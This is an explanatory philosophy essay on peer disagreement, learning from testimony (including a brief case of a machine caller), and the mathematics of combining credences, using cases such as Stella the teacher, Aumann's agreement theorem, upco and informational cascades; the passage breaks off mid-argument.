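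The equal weight view seems to need the principle that judgements screen evidence. Suppose the principle is false, and a peer disagrees with you after you have judged the evidence correctly. Your two judgements cancel out, but the original evidence still supports your answer, so you have a reason to prefer it. You could even use the evidence to argue that she isn't your peer. If judgements do screen evidence, you can't use the evidence in either way, and you are left with two equally good judgements that conflict. The calculation about the 100 dinners worked this way, using your track records and the fact that you disagreed, but not the numbers on the bill.

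Weatherson thinks the principle is false. One of his objections concerns Helen, a doctor who has been on duty for twelve hours. Doctors at that stage of a shift are usually too cautious. Helen isn't, but she has no reason to think so. She judges that a patient should probably have 100 micrograms of a drug, though further tests would rule out conditions in which it would harm him. If her judgement replaced the medical evidence, she should correct for her supposed caution and prescribe the drug without the tests. Weatherson calls this a horrible breach of good practice. A defender of equal weight could answer that she should become a little more confident that he should have the drug, but that the risk still justifies the tests, so the case bears more on how doctors should act than on what they should believe.

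He also points out that standard probability theory requires a credence of 1 in every truth of arithmetic. If you judge that 70 × 0.6 = 42 and then learn that you are bad at arithmetic, you can't lower your credence without breaking its rules.

His most serious objection is that the principle leads to a regress. If your judgement replaces the evidence, you have to make a new judgement on the basis of the old one. That new judgement replaces the old one, and so on, until you have no evidence left. You could escape if your judgement stayed the same each time you reflected on it, but reasonable judgements often don't. Weatherson imagines someone who knows he is slightly overconfident about baseball. If his credence that a team will win is x, the credence that his judgement really warrants is

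x + sin(2πx)/50

For a credence of 0.75, this gives 0.73. If he then corrects 0.73, he gets about 0.71, and if he keeps correcting, his credence approaches 0.5. The only credences that need no correction are 0, 0.5 and 1. But if the home team is much stronger, he should think it will probably win, not that it has an even chance or is certain to win.

Correcting your judgement only once would also stop the regress, but Weatherson sees no good reason to stop there rather than at the evidence. He thinks that if you know a basket contains two apples, two oranges and no other fruit, you should believe it contains four pieces of fruit, even if you have made mistakes with simple sums before.

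In his later book *Normative Externalism* (2019), Weatherson argues more generally that people should follow the correct principles, whether or not they accept them. He says that philosophers who rely on judgments to screen evidence have got things "back to front".

### How conciliationists reply

Conciliationists think you should move towards the view of a peer who disagrees with you. Christensen's remarks about Alice and Ben suggest how they could answer the argument that the evidence breaks the tie. Your judgement is your reading of the evidence, not a further piece of evidence, and your peer's judgement is a reason to doubt that reading. The evidence may favour you, but you can't use it to settle the dispute unless you can tell which view it supports, and that is what the two of you disagree about. Christensen also says only that you must set your reasons aside to some extent, which is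 weaker than saying that they no longer count.

Christensen accepts part of the objection about arithmetic. Someone who rightly doubts her own reasoning may have to give up another ideal, such as believing everything that follows from what she knows. Aleks Knoks develops this idea in *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic*, treating the requirements of rationality as ideals that can conflict rather than strict rules. In *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism*, Christensen (2011) adds that less conciliatory views face some of the same difficulties. If a drugged reasoner should lose even a little confidence in a valid argument, her credence in a logical truth will fall below 1 on Kelly's total evidence view too.

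Another problem is that able philosophers disagree about the equal weight view itself. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* gives Kelly as an example of someone who rejects the view and seems to be a peer of its defenders. By their own standard, those defenders should be less sure of it. Christensen told the magazine 3:16am that he is significantly less confident than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists agreed with him, though he suspects he is still a little more confident than his view allows. Still, a view can be true even if its defenders shouldn't be certain of it.

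A more practical worry is that conciliationists would have to suspend judgement about almost everything in politics and philosophy. Elga answers with the case of Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about related questions, such as whether humans have souls and what place rights have in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion and doesn't count her as a peer, however clever and well informed she is. Elga says that if Ann set aside the related questions as well, she would have no definite opinion about how good Beth's moral judgement was.

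This lets Ann keep her convictions, but it has a serious drawback. She can discount Beth because they disagree about so much, while someone who shares most of her politics can change her views a great deal. Elga accepts that in practice you will defer most to people whose views on related questions are close to your own. But the argument about the horse races was meant to stop people from rating themselves above others by assuming they had been right in earlier disagreements, and Ann seems to be doing something very similar.

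The equal weight view is therefore most convincing where people have track records that anyone can check, as with restaurant bills and weather forecasts. Elsewhere, Kelly's later view is easier to defend, although it is less precise. On both views the middle thesis is false, because a peer's belief can be a reason to change your mind even when you already have all her evidence. Richard Feldman (2009) denies that any general rule for disagreements is true, beyond following the evidence, but he too thinks that higher-order evidence can profoundly affect what you should believe.

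### "I have read all that and I still disagree"

If someone tells you during a discussion that an equally able person has seen the same evidence and disagrees, the obvious response is to look at the evidence again. Philosophers differ about what you should believe if you have already done that or don't have time to.

On Kelly's early view, your friend's remark is useful because it may draw your attention to an argument you dismissed too quickly. If you recheck the evidence and it does support you, you can keep your credence where it was. But someone who has misread the timetable can do the same, misread it again and feel just as entitled to her opinion.

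Suppose you and an equally able friend disagree about the last bus. On the equal weight view, you should ask how likely you would have thought she was to be right in such a disagreement, before you worked out your own answer. If you would have given her an even chance, you should now give her answer an even chance, even if she can't point to a mistake in your reasoning. You can also ask how she checked and how sure she is, because her answers may show that one of you was more careful.

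Suppose you and an equally able person read the same timetable and disagree about what it says. On the total evidence view, you should move towards her reading, but how far depends on how easy the timetable is to read. You can stay fairly confident in your own reading if it has a single column in large print, but you should move further if it has six footnotes about public holidays. You should move further still if two strangers have separately read it as she does.

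Weatherson would say you should believe what the timetable supports. He accepts that you usually lose your justification for a conclusion if a friend won't draw it too. But he thinks some steps in reasoning, like counting four pieces of fruit, are so basic that you can rely on them without first showing that they are reliable. How you should act is a separate question. The doctors in his example should act only when the medical evidence and the evidence about their own reliability both favour it. By the same reasoning, you might still believe the last bus is coming but ask your friend to check for taxis.

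## Must a speaker believe what they say for you to learn from it?

So far, your friend at the bus stop has believed what she told you. Suppose instead that she tells you the last Sunday bus leaves at 11.40, because the timetable lists that time, but she privately thinks the timetable is wrong. If the timetable is right, you seem to have learned from her when the bus leaves, even though she doesn't believe what she told you.

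On the traditional view of testimony, you can't learn this from her word. Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, quote the philosopher Robert Audi's version, in which p stands for any claim: "I cannot (testimonially) give you knowledge that p without knowing that p". We can state this as a principle:

A hearer knows that p on the basis of a speaker's word only if the speaker knows that p.

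According to the transmission principle, speakers can pass on knowledge only if they have it themselves. Jennifer Lackey rejects the principle, but in Marshall's interview *On Testimony* she explains its appeal by comparing testimony to a line of people passing buckets of water. Nobody can pass on a bucket they don't have, and somebody must have got the water from outside the line. Defenders of the principle also compare testimony to memory. They say that if you didn't know something yesterday, you can't come to know it today just by remembering it.

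Philosophers generally think that you can't know something unless you believe it, and that a lucky guess isn't knowledge. So the principle requires a speaker to believe what she says, to have formed the belief in a reliable way, and to have no good reason to give it up. Lackey gives a counterexample to each requirement.

### Learning from words

In *Learning from Words* (2008), Lackey argues that hearers learn from a speaker's statements, not from the speaker's beliefs. The statement must be reliable, meaning roughly that the speaker wouldn't easily have made it if it were false. The hearer also needs some reason to trust it, which might be that the hearer is at an astronomy lecture rather than an astrology lecture, or that the speaker is only giving her name.

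Her best-known case is about Stella, a devout Christian who teaches fourth grade. Stella has believed in creationism since she was very young, and she thinks evolutionary theory is false. She accepts that the scientific evidence against her is overwhelming, and says that her belief rests on faith. She doesn't think she should impose her religion on her pupils, and she sees it as her duty to teach whatever the available evidence best supports. She therefore uses reliable library books to write reliable notes, and tells the class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She never mentions her own views, and the children believe what she tells them.

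Lackey thinks the children now know where modern humans came from, even though Stella doesn't know it herself, because she doesn't believe it. Lackey uses the case to argue that a speaker need not believe what she says for others to learn from it. Apart from that belief, Stella has everything you could want from a teacher, including a good understanding of the evidence.

Lackey uses another case to argue against the requirement that the speaker's beliefs be reliable. Bertha has a brain lesion that makes her consistently mistake one kind of animal for another, so that she believes every zebra is an elephant. She then has an operation that makes her misreport her beliefs just as consistently, so that when she thinks she sees an elephant, she says it is a zebra. Bertha is wrong about the animals and says something she doesn't believe, but what she says is true. Lackey concludes that people could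 learn about animals from her.

A calculation shows why someone might think you can learn from a speaker who doesn't believe what they say. Suppose a safari park has only zebras and elephants. An ordinary guide recognises the animals 90% of the time, and 95% of the time he says what he believes. He names the right animal if he gets both steps right or both wrong, so he is right with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. Suppose Bertha mistakes one animal for the other 90% of the time, and 95% of the time says the opposite of what she believes. Her probability of being right is also 0.86, so her statement is as good evidence as his if you only want to know which animal is behind the fence.

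A third case, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, challenges the requirement that a speaker have no good reason to give up her belief. An eye doctor tells Persia that his drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. He is usually right, but this time the drops have no such effect. Persia ignores the warning for no good reason, sees a badger in the car park, and later tells her friend Fred about it. Persia isn't justified in believing there was a badger, because she had good reason to distrust her eyes. Fred has heard nothing about the drops and has good reason to trust her, so Lackey thinks he knows there was a badger. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests in reply that if the warning was serious enough to make Persia's belief improper, it made her statement improper too, and Fred shouldn't gain from her carelessness. This seems harsh on Fred, but it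 is hard to say he has learned something when Persia would have told him the same thing if the drops had worked as expected.

### Was it really Stella's testimony?

Some defenders of the principle say that a speaker like Stella only relays what others have said. In Carter and Nickel's simple example of relaying, Rupert has laryngitis and can't get his laptop online, so his eight-year-old son Ian phones the internet provider and repeats the instructions to him. Ian doesn't understand them, but Rupert uses them to fix the connection. It is natural to say that Rupert learned from the provider and that Ian was more like an answering machine. You could say the same about your friend if she only read the timetable aloud.

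Unlike Ian, Stella understands the lesson, chooses the material and presents it as true. But Sebastian Kletzl argues that she is still reporting what others say. A lecturer on Plato's *Parmenides* will sometimes say "Plato claims that" and sometimes leave it out, but she is talking about the dialogue throughout. In the same way, Stella's lesson would mean "according to biologists, modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*", and she knows that biologists say this. Carter and Nickel answer that science lessons follow different conventions. Pupils take a science teacher to be telling them about the world, and Stella knows this and does nothing to correct them.

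Another reply is that the children are really relying on the school. In an earlier version of Lackey's case, the teacher gives the lesson because the school board requires it, so one could say that the board is the real speaker and that it knows the lesson is true. Audi argues that the children don't have knowledge if they rely only on their teacher's word, because she would teach them something false if her job depended on it. He allows that they may have knowledge if they also rely on the school to make sure its teachers tell the truth, but says this knowledge doesn't come from testimony alone.

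The first half of the dilemma is a fair objection to the case of a teacher who follows orders, but a weaker one to the case of Stella, who goes to the library to find out what the evidence supports and would have taught something else if the evidence had been different. The second half would exclude too much. As Peter Graham has pointed out, almost every pupil assumes that teachers usually teach what is true, so on Audi's reasoning hardly anything people learn in classrooms would count as testimony.

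Faulkner (2009), in his review of Lackey's book, has a better reply. He accepts that the children know and that Stella doesn't, but he thinks this shows only that philosophers have stated the principle badly. The children got their belief from Stella, but it counts as knowledge because she connects them to someone who knew, such as the biologists whose books she read. The revised principle requires only that someone earlier in the chain knew the claim without relying on testimony.

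That reply doesn't help with Bertha, since nobody told her about the zebra. Faulkner says that we can learn from her only as we learn from a thermometer, by having evidence that her statements tend to be true. He doesn't count this as learning from testimony, which in central cases involves people telling us what they believe. Lackey does, so they disagree partly about what "testimony" covers. Another reason Bertha is a weaker example than Stella is that a visitor who doesn't know about her condition will wrongly assume both that she recognises zebras and that she says what she thinks. His belief is true only because her two faults cancel out. If he found out, he would have to start again and ask how well they cancel.

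### A claim that nobody in the chain believes

Carter and Nickel look for a case in which nobody in the chain knows. They first imagine Bella, a creationist researcher who finds fossils showing that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She writes a report and shows it only to Stella, who teaches the result. Neither believes it. But Stella could have read the same thing in any introductory textbook, so people who do know it may still be supporting what she says.

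They therefore replace the fossils with a particle that a prominent theory predicts but nobody has observed. Finding it would be compelling evidence against a certain religious doctrine. Three brilliant physicists who hold that doctrine receive generous, unconditional grants from a religious foundation called God and Truth. Each builds a laboratory and expects to show that the particle does not appear. One of them observes it and sends a paper to *Nature*, which asks the other two to review it because they are the best qualified. They repeat the experiment and get the same result, and the journal publishes the paper. Stella then teaches her physics class that the particle exists. Her pupils believe it, although neither she nor the physicists do.

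This case answers Faulkner's reply as he stated it, because if the pupils know that the particle exists, they are the first people in the chain to know it. It also avoids Audi's worry about a teacher following orders, because the course is an elective and Stella chose to include the result.

Carter and Nickel are less successful when they use the case against Kletzl. They argue that Stella couldn't know that "according to" the physicist the particle exists, because he doesn't believe it does. But Kletzl was talking about what people assert, and the physicist asserted in *Nature* that the particle exists. Carter and Nickel's earlier point about how pupils understand science lessons is a better answer to Kletzl.

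The philosopher Tyler Burge accepts that no single person in such a chain needs to know the claim, but he replies that the chain can know it collectively, as a group of mathematicians might know a long proof that none of them fully understands. Carter and Nickel worry that this is dogmatic, and they have a point, because if we say that the chain must have known just because the pupils do, no example could count against the principle. Burge needs an independent way of telling when a group knows something.

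Even so, the case depends heavily on what the physicists believe. They have to believe that their detectors worked, that they recorded the readings correctly, and that the result meets the usual standards of physics. If they lacked these beliefs too, nobody could learn from their paper. Carter and Nickel therefore show that nobody in the chain has to believe the claim itself, but a defender of the traditional view could still say that somebody has to know the evidence for it. Similarly, Zimmerman (2008), in another review of *Learning from Words*, notes Lackey's admission that a speaker who gives you knowledge without having it will probably have to meet other psychological conditions, which are often more demanding than belief.

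### Giving your word

Lackey and Faulkner both ask what connects a statement to the facts. Richard Moran, Edward Hinchman and Benjamin McMyler think this overlooks the importance of the speaker giving you her word. On their assurance view, a speaker who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, and this is part of your reason to believe it.

Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, distinguishes telling someone something from merely asserting it in their presence. You tell someone that p if you assert p and they recognise that you intend this very recognition to give them a reason to believe it. In his example, Stephen thinks Anna was cruel to her mother during a visit to her parents, but if he tells her so, they will have a row. So on the way home he muses aloud that her mother looked sad and that some of the remarks seemed a bit cruel. Anna learns what he thinks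 and can treat it as evidence. But he hasn't given her his word, so she has no special right to demand that he justify his opinion.

Hinchman thinks a speaker can also assert a claim without inviting the listener to trust them, for example by saying "don't take my word for it" and naming a book. The listener can then look at the book instead.

Moran also thinks a speaker's belief sometimes doesn't matter. In *Problems of Sincerity* (2005), he points out that someone who takes you through a proof wants the steps to convince you, whatever you assume about her opinion. The same is true in a formal debate. A student in an exam can explain the causes of the American Civil War as the lecturer presented them without deceiving anyone, even if she privately disagrees. Sincerity matters when the speaker wants you to believe her, and not just the argument.

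Moran argues that sincerity does more than let you find out what the speaker believes. He compares telling to thanking. You may be able to see from someone's face that he is grateful, but when he thanks you, he also acknowledges his gratitude and addresses it to you. Similarly, a speaker who tells you something takes on the job of explaining what she means and answering your request for reasons. If you had merely read her mind, you would have to work out for yourself what her belief was worth. Moran adds that sincere speakers say what they think they believe, and they can be wrong about that, so sincerity doesn't guarantee that you will find out what they really believe.

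The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one argument that an assurance differs from ordinary evidence. A fingerprint in an ice cream shop is evidence that you were there whether or not you meant to leave it, but an assurance counts as a reason for belief only if you intend it as one.

One objection is that a promise of truth is worthless if the speaker is unreliable. Suppose a man at the bus stop gives you his solemn word that the last bus has gone, but he always misreads timetables. He is sincere and ready to take the blame if he is wrong, but that gives you no reason to start walking. Hinchman agrees. He thinks your trust justifies your belief only if the speaker is reliable on the subject and there is no evidence against him that you ought to have. He compares this to memory. You can reasonably trust your memory that you ate cereal this morning without first collecting evidence that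 your memory is reliable, but it does have to be reliable.

Lackey replies that if testimony must be reliable to justify belief, it is hard to see what the speaker's assurance adds. Suppose your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn, a stranger, overhears. Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do and is just as good at judging what people say. Your belief seems no better justified than Evelyn's, even though your friend gave her word only to you.

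The best answer is that you can do things Evelyn can't. You can ask your friend how she knows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, McMyler and Moran think you may also have a right to complain if she was wrong. The chance to ask is valuable because it may get you the support for the claim, but until you have asked, you and Evelyn should have the same credence in it. Knowing you might complain could make your friend more careful, but Evelyn benefits from that care too.

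Even when a speaker takes responsibility for a claim, you are still responsible for deciding whether to trust them. Sanford Goldberg compares a hearer to someone hiring a lawyer. The lawyer takes responsibility for the legal work, but the client still has to choose a good lawyer. Small children also pose a problem for Hinchman's account of an invitation to trust. They learn a great deal from their parents, but to recognise such an invitation they would have to think about what their parents intend them to think, and most children can't do that until they are five or six.

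The assurance view therefore explains what speakers take on when they tell people things, and why they may feel slighted when nobody believes them, more convincingly than it explains how likely their statements are to be true. Stella isn't sincere in Moran's sense but could answer any pupil who asked for the evidence, while the man who misreads timetables is sincere but can't give you a good answer.

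### Speakers that may have no beliefs

Machines are a harder test for both the transmission principle and the assurance view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Christopher Green in which a credit card company uses a computer-generated voice to phone you about suspicious activity on your account. If belief requires consciousness and the machine has none, it doesn't believe what it says. Yet you can surely learn from the call that something is wrong with your account.

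A defender of the transmission principle can say that this isn't testimony, because a machine can't perform the act of telling. Green replies that you might not be able to distinguish the call from one made by a human employee. You would understand it using the same ability and form the same belief, equally well supported, so he sees no point in classifying the two beliefs differently. On the assurance view there is a difference, because a machine that isn't conscious can't take responsibility for anything, although the company that set it up can. Whether or not we call it testimony, you can learn from the call without settling whether the machine has beliefs. You need some reason to think that it wouldn't have called if your account were in order.

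### What belief contributes

With people, the speaker's belief usually gives you reason to trust what they say. Most speakers aren't reading from a syllabus or reporting a result others have checked. Your friend looks at the timetable, forms a belief about the bus, and tells you what she believes. If she had believed something else, she would have told you something else. Her statement depends on the facts mainly through her belief, so you have good reason to care whether she is sincere.

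The guide at the safari park shows why this is a good arrangement. He would be right 90% of the time instead of 86% if he became perfectly honest, and 95% of the time if his eyesight became perfect instead. Any improvement in his beliefs or honesty makes his statements more reliable. But Bertha would be right only 10% of the time if she became perfectly honest, and only 5% of the time if she saw the animals perfectly instead.

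Zimmerman makes a similar point about people in general. He accepts that the children can learn from Stella, but thinks she is very unusual. People who value faith over evidence when they form their beliefs tend to do the same when they speak. When people do treat the two differently, they more often care about the truth in deciding what to believe and about other things in deciding what to say. He thinks liars, flatterers and schemers vastly outnumber people like Stella, so it is reasonable for listeners to reject statements that don't reflect the speaker's own view.

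He also asks what would happen if the children discovered that Stella didn't believe her own lesson. Many would want to know why, and some might come to share her faith. He takes this to suggest that their trust rested partly on an assumption about what she believed. That may be true, but her explanation should also reassure anyone who cares only about the evidence. Unexplained doubt can be a sign of counterevidence, but Stella would tell the children that the evidence overwhelmingly supports evolution and that she believes in creation on faith. This gives them no new reason to doubt what she taught them.

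You can treat your friend's doubts about the timetable the same way. If she distrusts it because she saw a notice about roadworks, her disbelief matters more than the time she told you. But you can still rely on 11.40 if she distrusts it only because she is always gloomy about buses.

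## Is it better to exchange conclusions or evidence?

Suppose you and your friend at the bus stop are both honest, but only you have read the timetable and only she has just passed a bus driver walking home. You could tell each other how likely you think it is that the last bus has gone, or what you saw. Exchanging credences is quicker. It would even be enough to end a disagreement between perfectly rational people, although they might miss the best answer that their combined evidence allows.

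### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people must have the same credence in a claim, however different their information, if:

1. they started with the same prior;
2. each of them has updated it correctly on what they have learned since;
3. their current credences are common knowledge.

Something is common knowledge between you and your friend if you both know it, you each know that the other knows it, you each know that the other knows that you know it, and so on without end. If you both watch a bus leave and see each other watching, it is common knowledge that the bus has left.

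Aumann called his proof "mathematically trivial". Suppose you and a friend have common knowledge that your credence in a claim is 0.7. Your private information narrows the possibilities left open by your common knowledge to one of several groups. Your credence must be 0.7 whichever group it is, because otherwise your friend couldn't be sure of it. If the claim's probability is 0.7 within every group, it is also 0.7 across all the groups together. If it were also common knowledge that her credence was 0.4, the same reasoning would make the claim's probability 0.4 across the same possibilities. Since you share a prior, the claim can't have both probabilities.

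The third condition is stricter than it looks, because two people can know each other's credences and still disagree. Aumann's example uses four cards, numbered 1 to 4. A dealer draws one at random, and you and your friend want to know whether it is either the 1 or the 4. The dealer tells you whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and tells your friend only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1. You know it is the 1 or the 2, so your credence is 1/2. She knows it isn't the 4, so hers is 1/3. Each of you can work out the other's credence. But she can't rule out the 3, and if the card were the 3, you wouldn't know whether her credence was 1/3 or 1.

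Suppose she says "one third". You learn nothing about the card, so your credence stays at 1/2. If the card had been the 3, though, her remark would have ruled out the 4 for you, and your credence would have fallen to 0. So when you answer "still one half", she can rule out the 3, and her credence rises to 1/2 as well.

In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that two people will eventually agree just by taking turns stating their credences, if they share a prior and there are only finitely many things each might have learned. For any number of rounds, there are cases in which both people repeat the same conflicting credences until the last round and then suddenly agree. *Rational Dialogues* (2023), by the same two economists, describes a conversation in which two people take turns saying "1/4" four times and then both jump to 3/4. The listener learned from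 each repetition that the speaker hadn't seen certain things.

Real people rarely talk like this. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman points out that Aumann's proof needs assumptions that his statement of the theorem doesn't mention, including common knowledge of what the shared prior is and that both people update on it correctly. Aumann noticed that people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily". He thought this might count against the idea that rational people share a prior, but he also thought each might suspect the other of systematic bias.

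### When agreement teaches you nothing

Even if you meet all of Aumann's conditions, you may agree on a poor answer. Suppose you and your friend each toss a fair coin, look only at your own, and ask whether the two coins match. Whichever side yours shows, there is a 50% chance that hers shows the same. You would both say 50% whatever you saw, so your credences are common knowledge from the start, and repeating them teaches neither of you anything about the other's coin. If you show each other the coins, you will both know the answer.

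Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis recognised this gap between exchanging credences and exchanging information, but they proved that it is rare. For almost any prior, a single exchange of credences leads to the same answer as pooling the information would. For example, if both coins were slightly unfair and landed heads 51% of the time, your credence that they match would be 51% after seeing heads and 49% after seeing tails. Your friend could then tell from your credence how your coin landed, and compare it with her own coin to see whether they match.

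The mathematical result depends on people stating their credences exactly and working out exactly what they imply, so it is little help to people who would describe both 51% and 49% as "about half". In *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, Wei Dai (2009) thinks this makes the theorem much less useful than many rationalists had supposed. To learn from your friend's credence, you have to know everything she might have seen and what she would have believed in each case. She has to know that you know this, or she can't interpret your reply, and one mistake ruins the rest of the conversation. Dai concludes that it is much easier for two people to tell each other what they know.

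### Jane, James and the suspicious coin

Averaging people's conclusions takes less work, but it can go badly wrong, as Salamon and Rayhawk show in *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*. Jane and James each start with a 20% credence that a coin is biased, and they know that a biased coin would land heads 75% of the time. Each flips it five times in private. Jane then puts the chance that it is biased at 65%, and James puts it at 39%. The average is 52%, but the correct answer given all ten flips is 83%.

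Jane got five heads. The probability of that is 0.75⁵, or 0.237, if the coin is biased, and 0.5⁵, or 0.031, if it is fair, so her likelihood ratio is 7.6. James got four heads and a tail. For any particular order, the probability of that is 0.75⁴ × 0.25, or 0.079, if the coin is biased, and again 0.031 if it is fair, so his ratio is 2.5. Both started with odds of 1 to 4 that the coin was biased. Jane's flips raise these odds to 1.9 to 1, a probability of 65%, and James's raise them to 0.63 to 1, or 39%.

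If you know what kind of coin it is, James's flips tell you nothing more about Jane's. The probability of both sets of flips is therefore the probability of hers multiplied by the probability of his, whether the coin is biased or fair. This means that you can multiply the likelihood ratios too:

7.6 × 2.5 ≈ 19

The odds rise from 1:4 to about 19:4, which is 83%.

James thinks the coin is probably fair, but hearing his opinion should make Jane more confident that it is biased. His flips raised his credence that it is biased from 20% to 39%, so they are evidence of bias, though weaker than hers. Averaging their credences would miss this because it ignores where each person started.

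Multiplying the ratios would be a mistake if the flips weren't separate. If Jane and James had watched the same five heads, each would report a ratio of 7.6, and multiplying these would give them a credence of 94%. The right answer would still be 65%, because they would have only five flips between them. People who have read the same newspaper, or heard the same story from different friends, can easily make this mistake. Multiplying would also be a mistake if Jane had flipped the coin twenty times and mentioned only her five best results.

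### What a credence leaves out

Jane and James could have reached 83% without mentioning any flips. James knows that Jane started at 20%, so when she says 65%, he can work out that her likelihood ratio was 7.6. He also knows she flipped the coin five times, so he can tell that she got five heads. But he can do this only because they share a prior and both know what it is. If Jane had started at 50%, she would also have said 65% after seeing evidence with a ratio of only 1.9. From James's prior of 20%, their combined evidence would then support a credence of about 55%.

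Salamon and Rayhawk describe a similar problem in everyday life. You are very impressed by Jack, and your friend says he is probably quite clever but not extremely so. If she knows him well, you should think less of him. But if she has met him only once, was as impressed as you, and is cautious because few people are extremely clever, you should think more of him. Her opinion is the same in both cases, but her evidence points in opposite directions. To find out which, you can ask whether she has seen signs that Jack isn't brilliant or just hasn't seen much of him.

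Even when two people share a prior, neither may know how much evidence the other has. In another of Aumann's examples, you and your friend consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely. Each of you tosses it a few times in private, and you want to know how likely it is to land heads next. On this prior, the answer is the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. You get three heads and a tail, so your credence is 2/3. Your friend says hers is 1/3. She might have tossed the coin once and got a tail, or tossed it four times and got three tails and a head. Your pooled evidence supports a credence of 4/7, or 57%, in the first case and 50% in the second. Aumann's result implies that you would eventually agree if you kept exchanging credences, but she could just tell you how many times she tossed the coin.

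### A rule for combining credences

Sometimes all you have is another person's credence. In 2016, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran and three colleagues proposed a simple rule for such cases, called upco, which is short for "updating on the credences of others". You multiply your odds by the other person's odds. If your credence is p and hers is q, your new credence is

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Upco can produce a credence higher than either person's, which averaging never does. Suppose your credence in a claim is 95%, and someone with entirely separate evidence has a credence of 94%. Averaging the two makes you slightly less confident, even though you have just learned of strong new evidence for the claim. Upco raises your credence above 99%.

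Upco also gives the same result whatever order you hear people's credences in, while repeated averaging doesn't. Suppose you start at 50% and average your credence with each new one. If you meet someone at 90% and then someone at 10%, you move to 70% and then to 40%. In the opposite order, you move to 30% and then to 60%. Under upco, you end up at 50% either way.

Upco is exactly right when the other person started at 50%, judged her evidence correctly, and has evidence that is independent of yours. Her odds then equal her likelihood ratio, so you are multiplying your odds by the strength of her evidence. If she started anywhere else, you also multiply by her prior odds, which you may already have counted. The table shows what happens to Jane and James.

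| Situation | Jane | James | Average | Upco | Pooled evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start at 50%, separate flips | 88% | 72% | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Both start at 20%, separate flips | 65% | 39% | 52% | 55% | 83% |
| Both start at 50%, same five heads | 88% | 88% | 88% | 98% | 88% |

In the second row, upco is hardly better than averaging because it counts the low prior twice. If Jane and James know their shared prior, they can correct this by dividing the result by the prior odds once, which turns 1.2 to 1 into 4.8 to 1, or 83%. In the third row, averaging gives the right answer and upco makes them overconfident. Two epistemic peers who have seen the same evidence are in this situation, so upco is no argument against the equal weight view. Jane and James disagree because they have seen different things, but the friends with the restaurant bill disagree because one of them has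 made a mistake.

Critics of upco point to an ordinary die. You and your friend both think the chance of rolling a six is 1 in 6, so your odds are both 1 to 5. Multiplying them gives 1 to 25, which is absurd, because neither of you has learned anything about the die. A defender can answer that you should apply the rule to all six faces separately, and then each face keeps its probability of 1/6. But then the result depends on how you divide up the possibilities, and outside games of chance there is often no obvious way to do that.

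### When everyone follows the first few

The problem can get worse as more people join in. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, imagine a paper that one journal has rejected. A referee at a second journal who hears about this will reasonably be more inclined to reject it too. A referee at a third journal who hears about both rejections has even more reason to reject it, although the second referee may have relied partly on the first. At some point, a referee should reject the paper whatever he thinks of it himself. The economists call this an informational cascade, which begins when someone does best to copy the people before him and ignore his own evidence.

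Two urns illustrate their model. The red urn contains two red balls and one blue, and the blue urn contains two blue balls and one red. Someone picks an urn at random. People take turns to draw a ball from it in private, put it back, and announce which urn they think it is. They hear all the earlier guesses but don't see anyone else's draw.

- The first person draws a red ball and guesses red.
- If the second person also draws a red ball, he guesses red. If he draws a blue one, the two draws cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he guesses red.
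- The third person draws a blue ball. The first guess has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the red urn. The second has a ratio of only 1.25, because it might have come from the coin toss. Her own ball has a ratio of 1/2. Multiplying these gives odds of 1.25 to 1, so she should guess red despite what she drew.
- The fourth person knows that the third would have guessed red whatever she drew, so he learns nothing from her guess. He is in the same position as she was and should also guess red, as should everyone after him.

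The formula in their paper gives such a group a 2 in 7 chance (about 29%) of ending up in a cascade on the wrong urn. Adding more people doesn't help, because nobody learns anything from the later guesses. If people showed each other the balls, the majority of draws would point to the wrong urn only about 12% of the time with eleven people, and less than 0.1% of the time with 101. Everyone in the cascade reasons correctly and honestly, but the group can still go wrong because most people's evidence never reaches the others.

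Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested this with participants who drew from a hidden urn, announced their guesses in turn and earned money if they were right. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the first few guesses made it rational to ignore one's own draw and follow the others. This supports the model in the setting it describes, where people know exactly how good everyone's evidence is. In ordinary life, a listener may not realise that the tenth person to recommend a restaurant was only following the first two.

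Bikhchandani and colleagues also explain why such a consensus can collapse suddenly. After two guesses of red, the odds are 2.5 to 1 in favour of the red urn, and they are the same after a hundred. If somebody shows everyone a single blue ball, the odds fall to 1.25 to 1. The next person to draw a blue ball in private should then guess blue, even though a hundred people have guessed red.

People in the urn game could also avoid the cascade by stating their credences instead of just naming an urn. The first person would say 67% for red. The second would say 80% if he drew red and 50% if he drew blue, so the third would know what both had drawn. Exchanging conclusions does the most damage when people reduce them to yes or no.

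### What a stated credence is good for

Evidence takes time to share, and nobody could tell you everything that affects their opinion. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson write that merely knowing someone's opinion "provides a powerful summary of everything that person knows". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agrees, and thinks this conflicts with the usual advice to judge arguments and ignore who makes them. In *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2015), he argues that you should take an honest, rational friend's disagreement as seriously as a contradiction in your own thinking, even before you know her reasons.

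Aaronson had expected to prove that people need very long conversations to reach agreement, but he proved the opposite. Suppose two ideal reasoners share a prior and want their credences to be within ε of each other with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The number of messages they need is at most proportional to

1 / (δε²)

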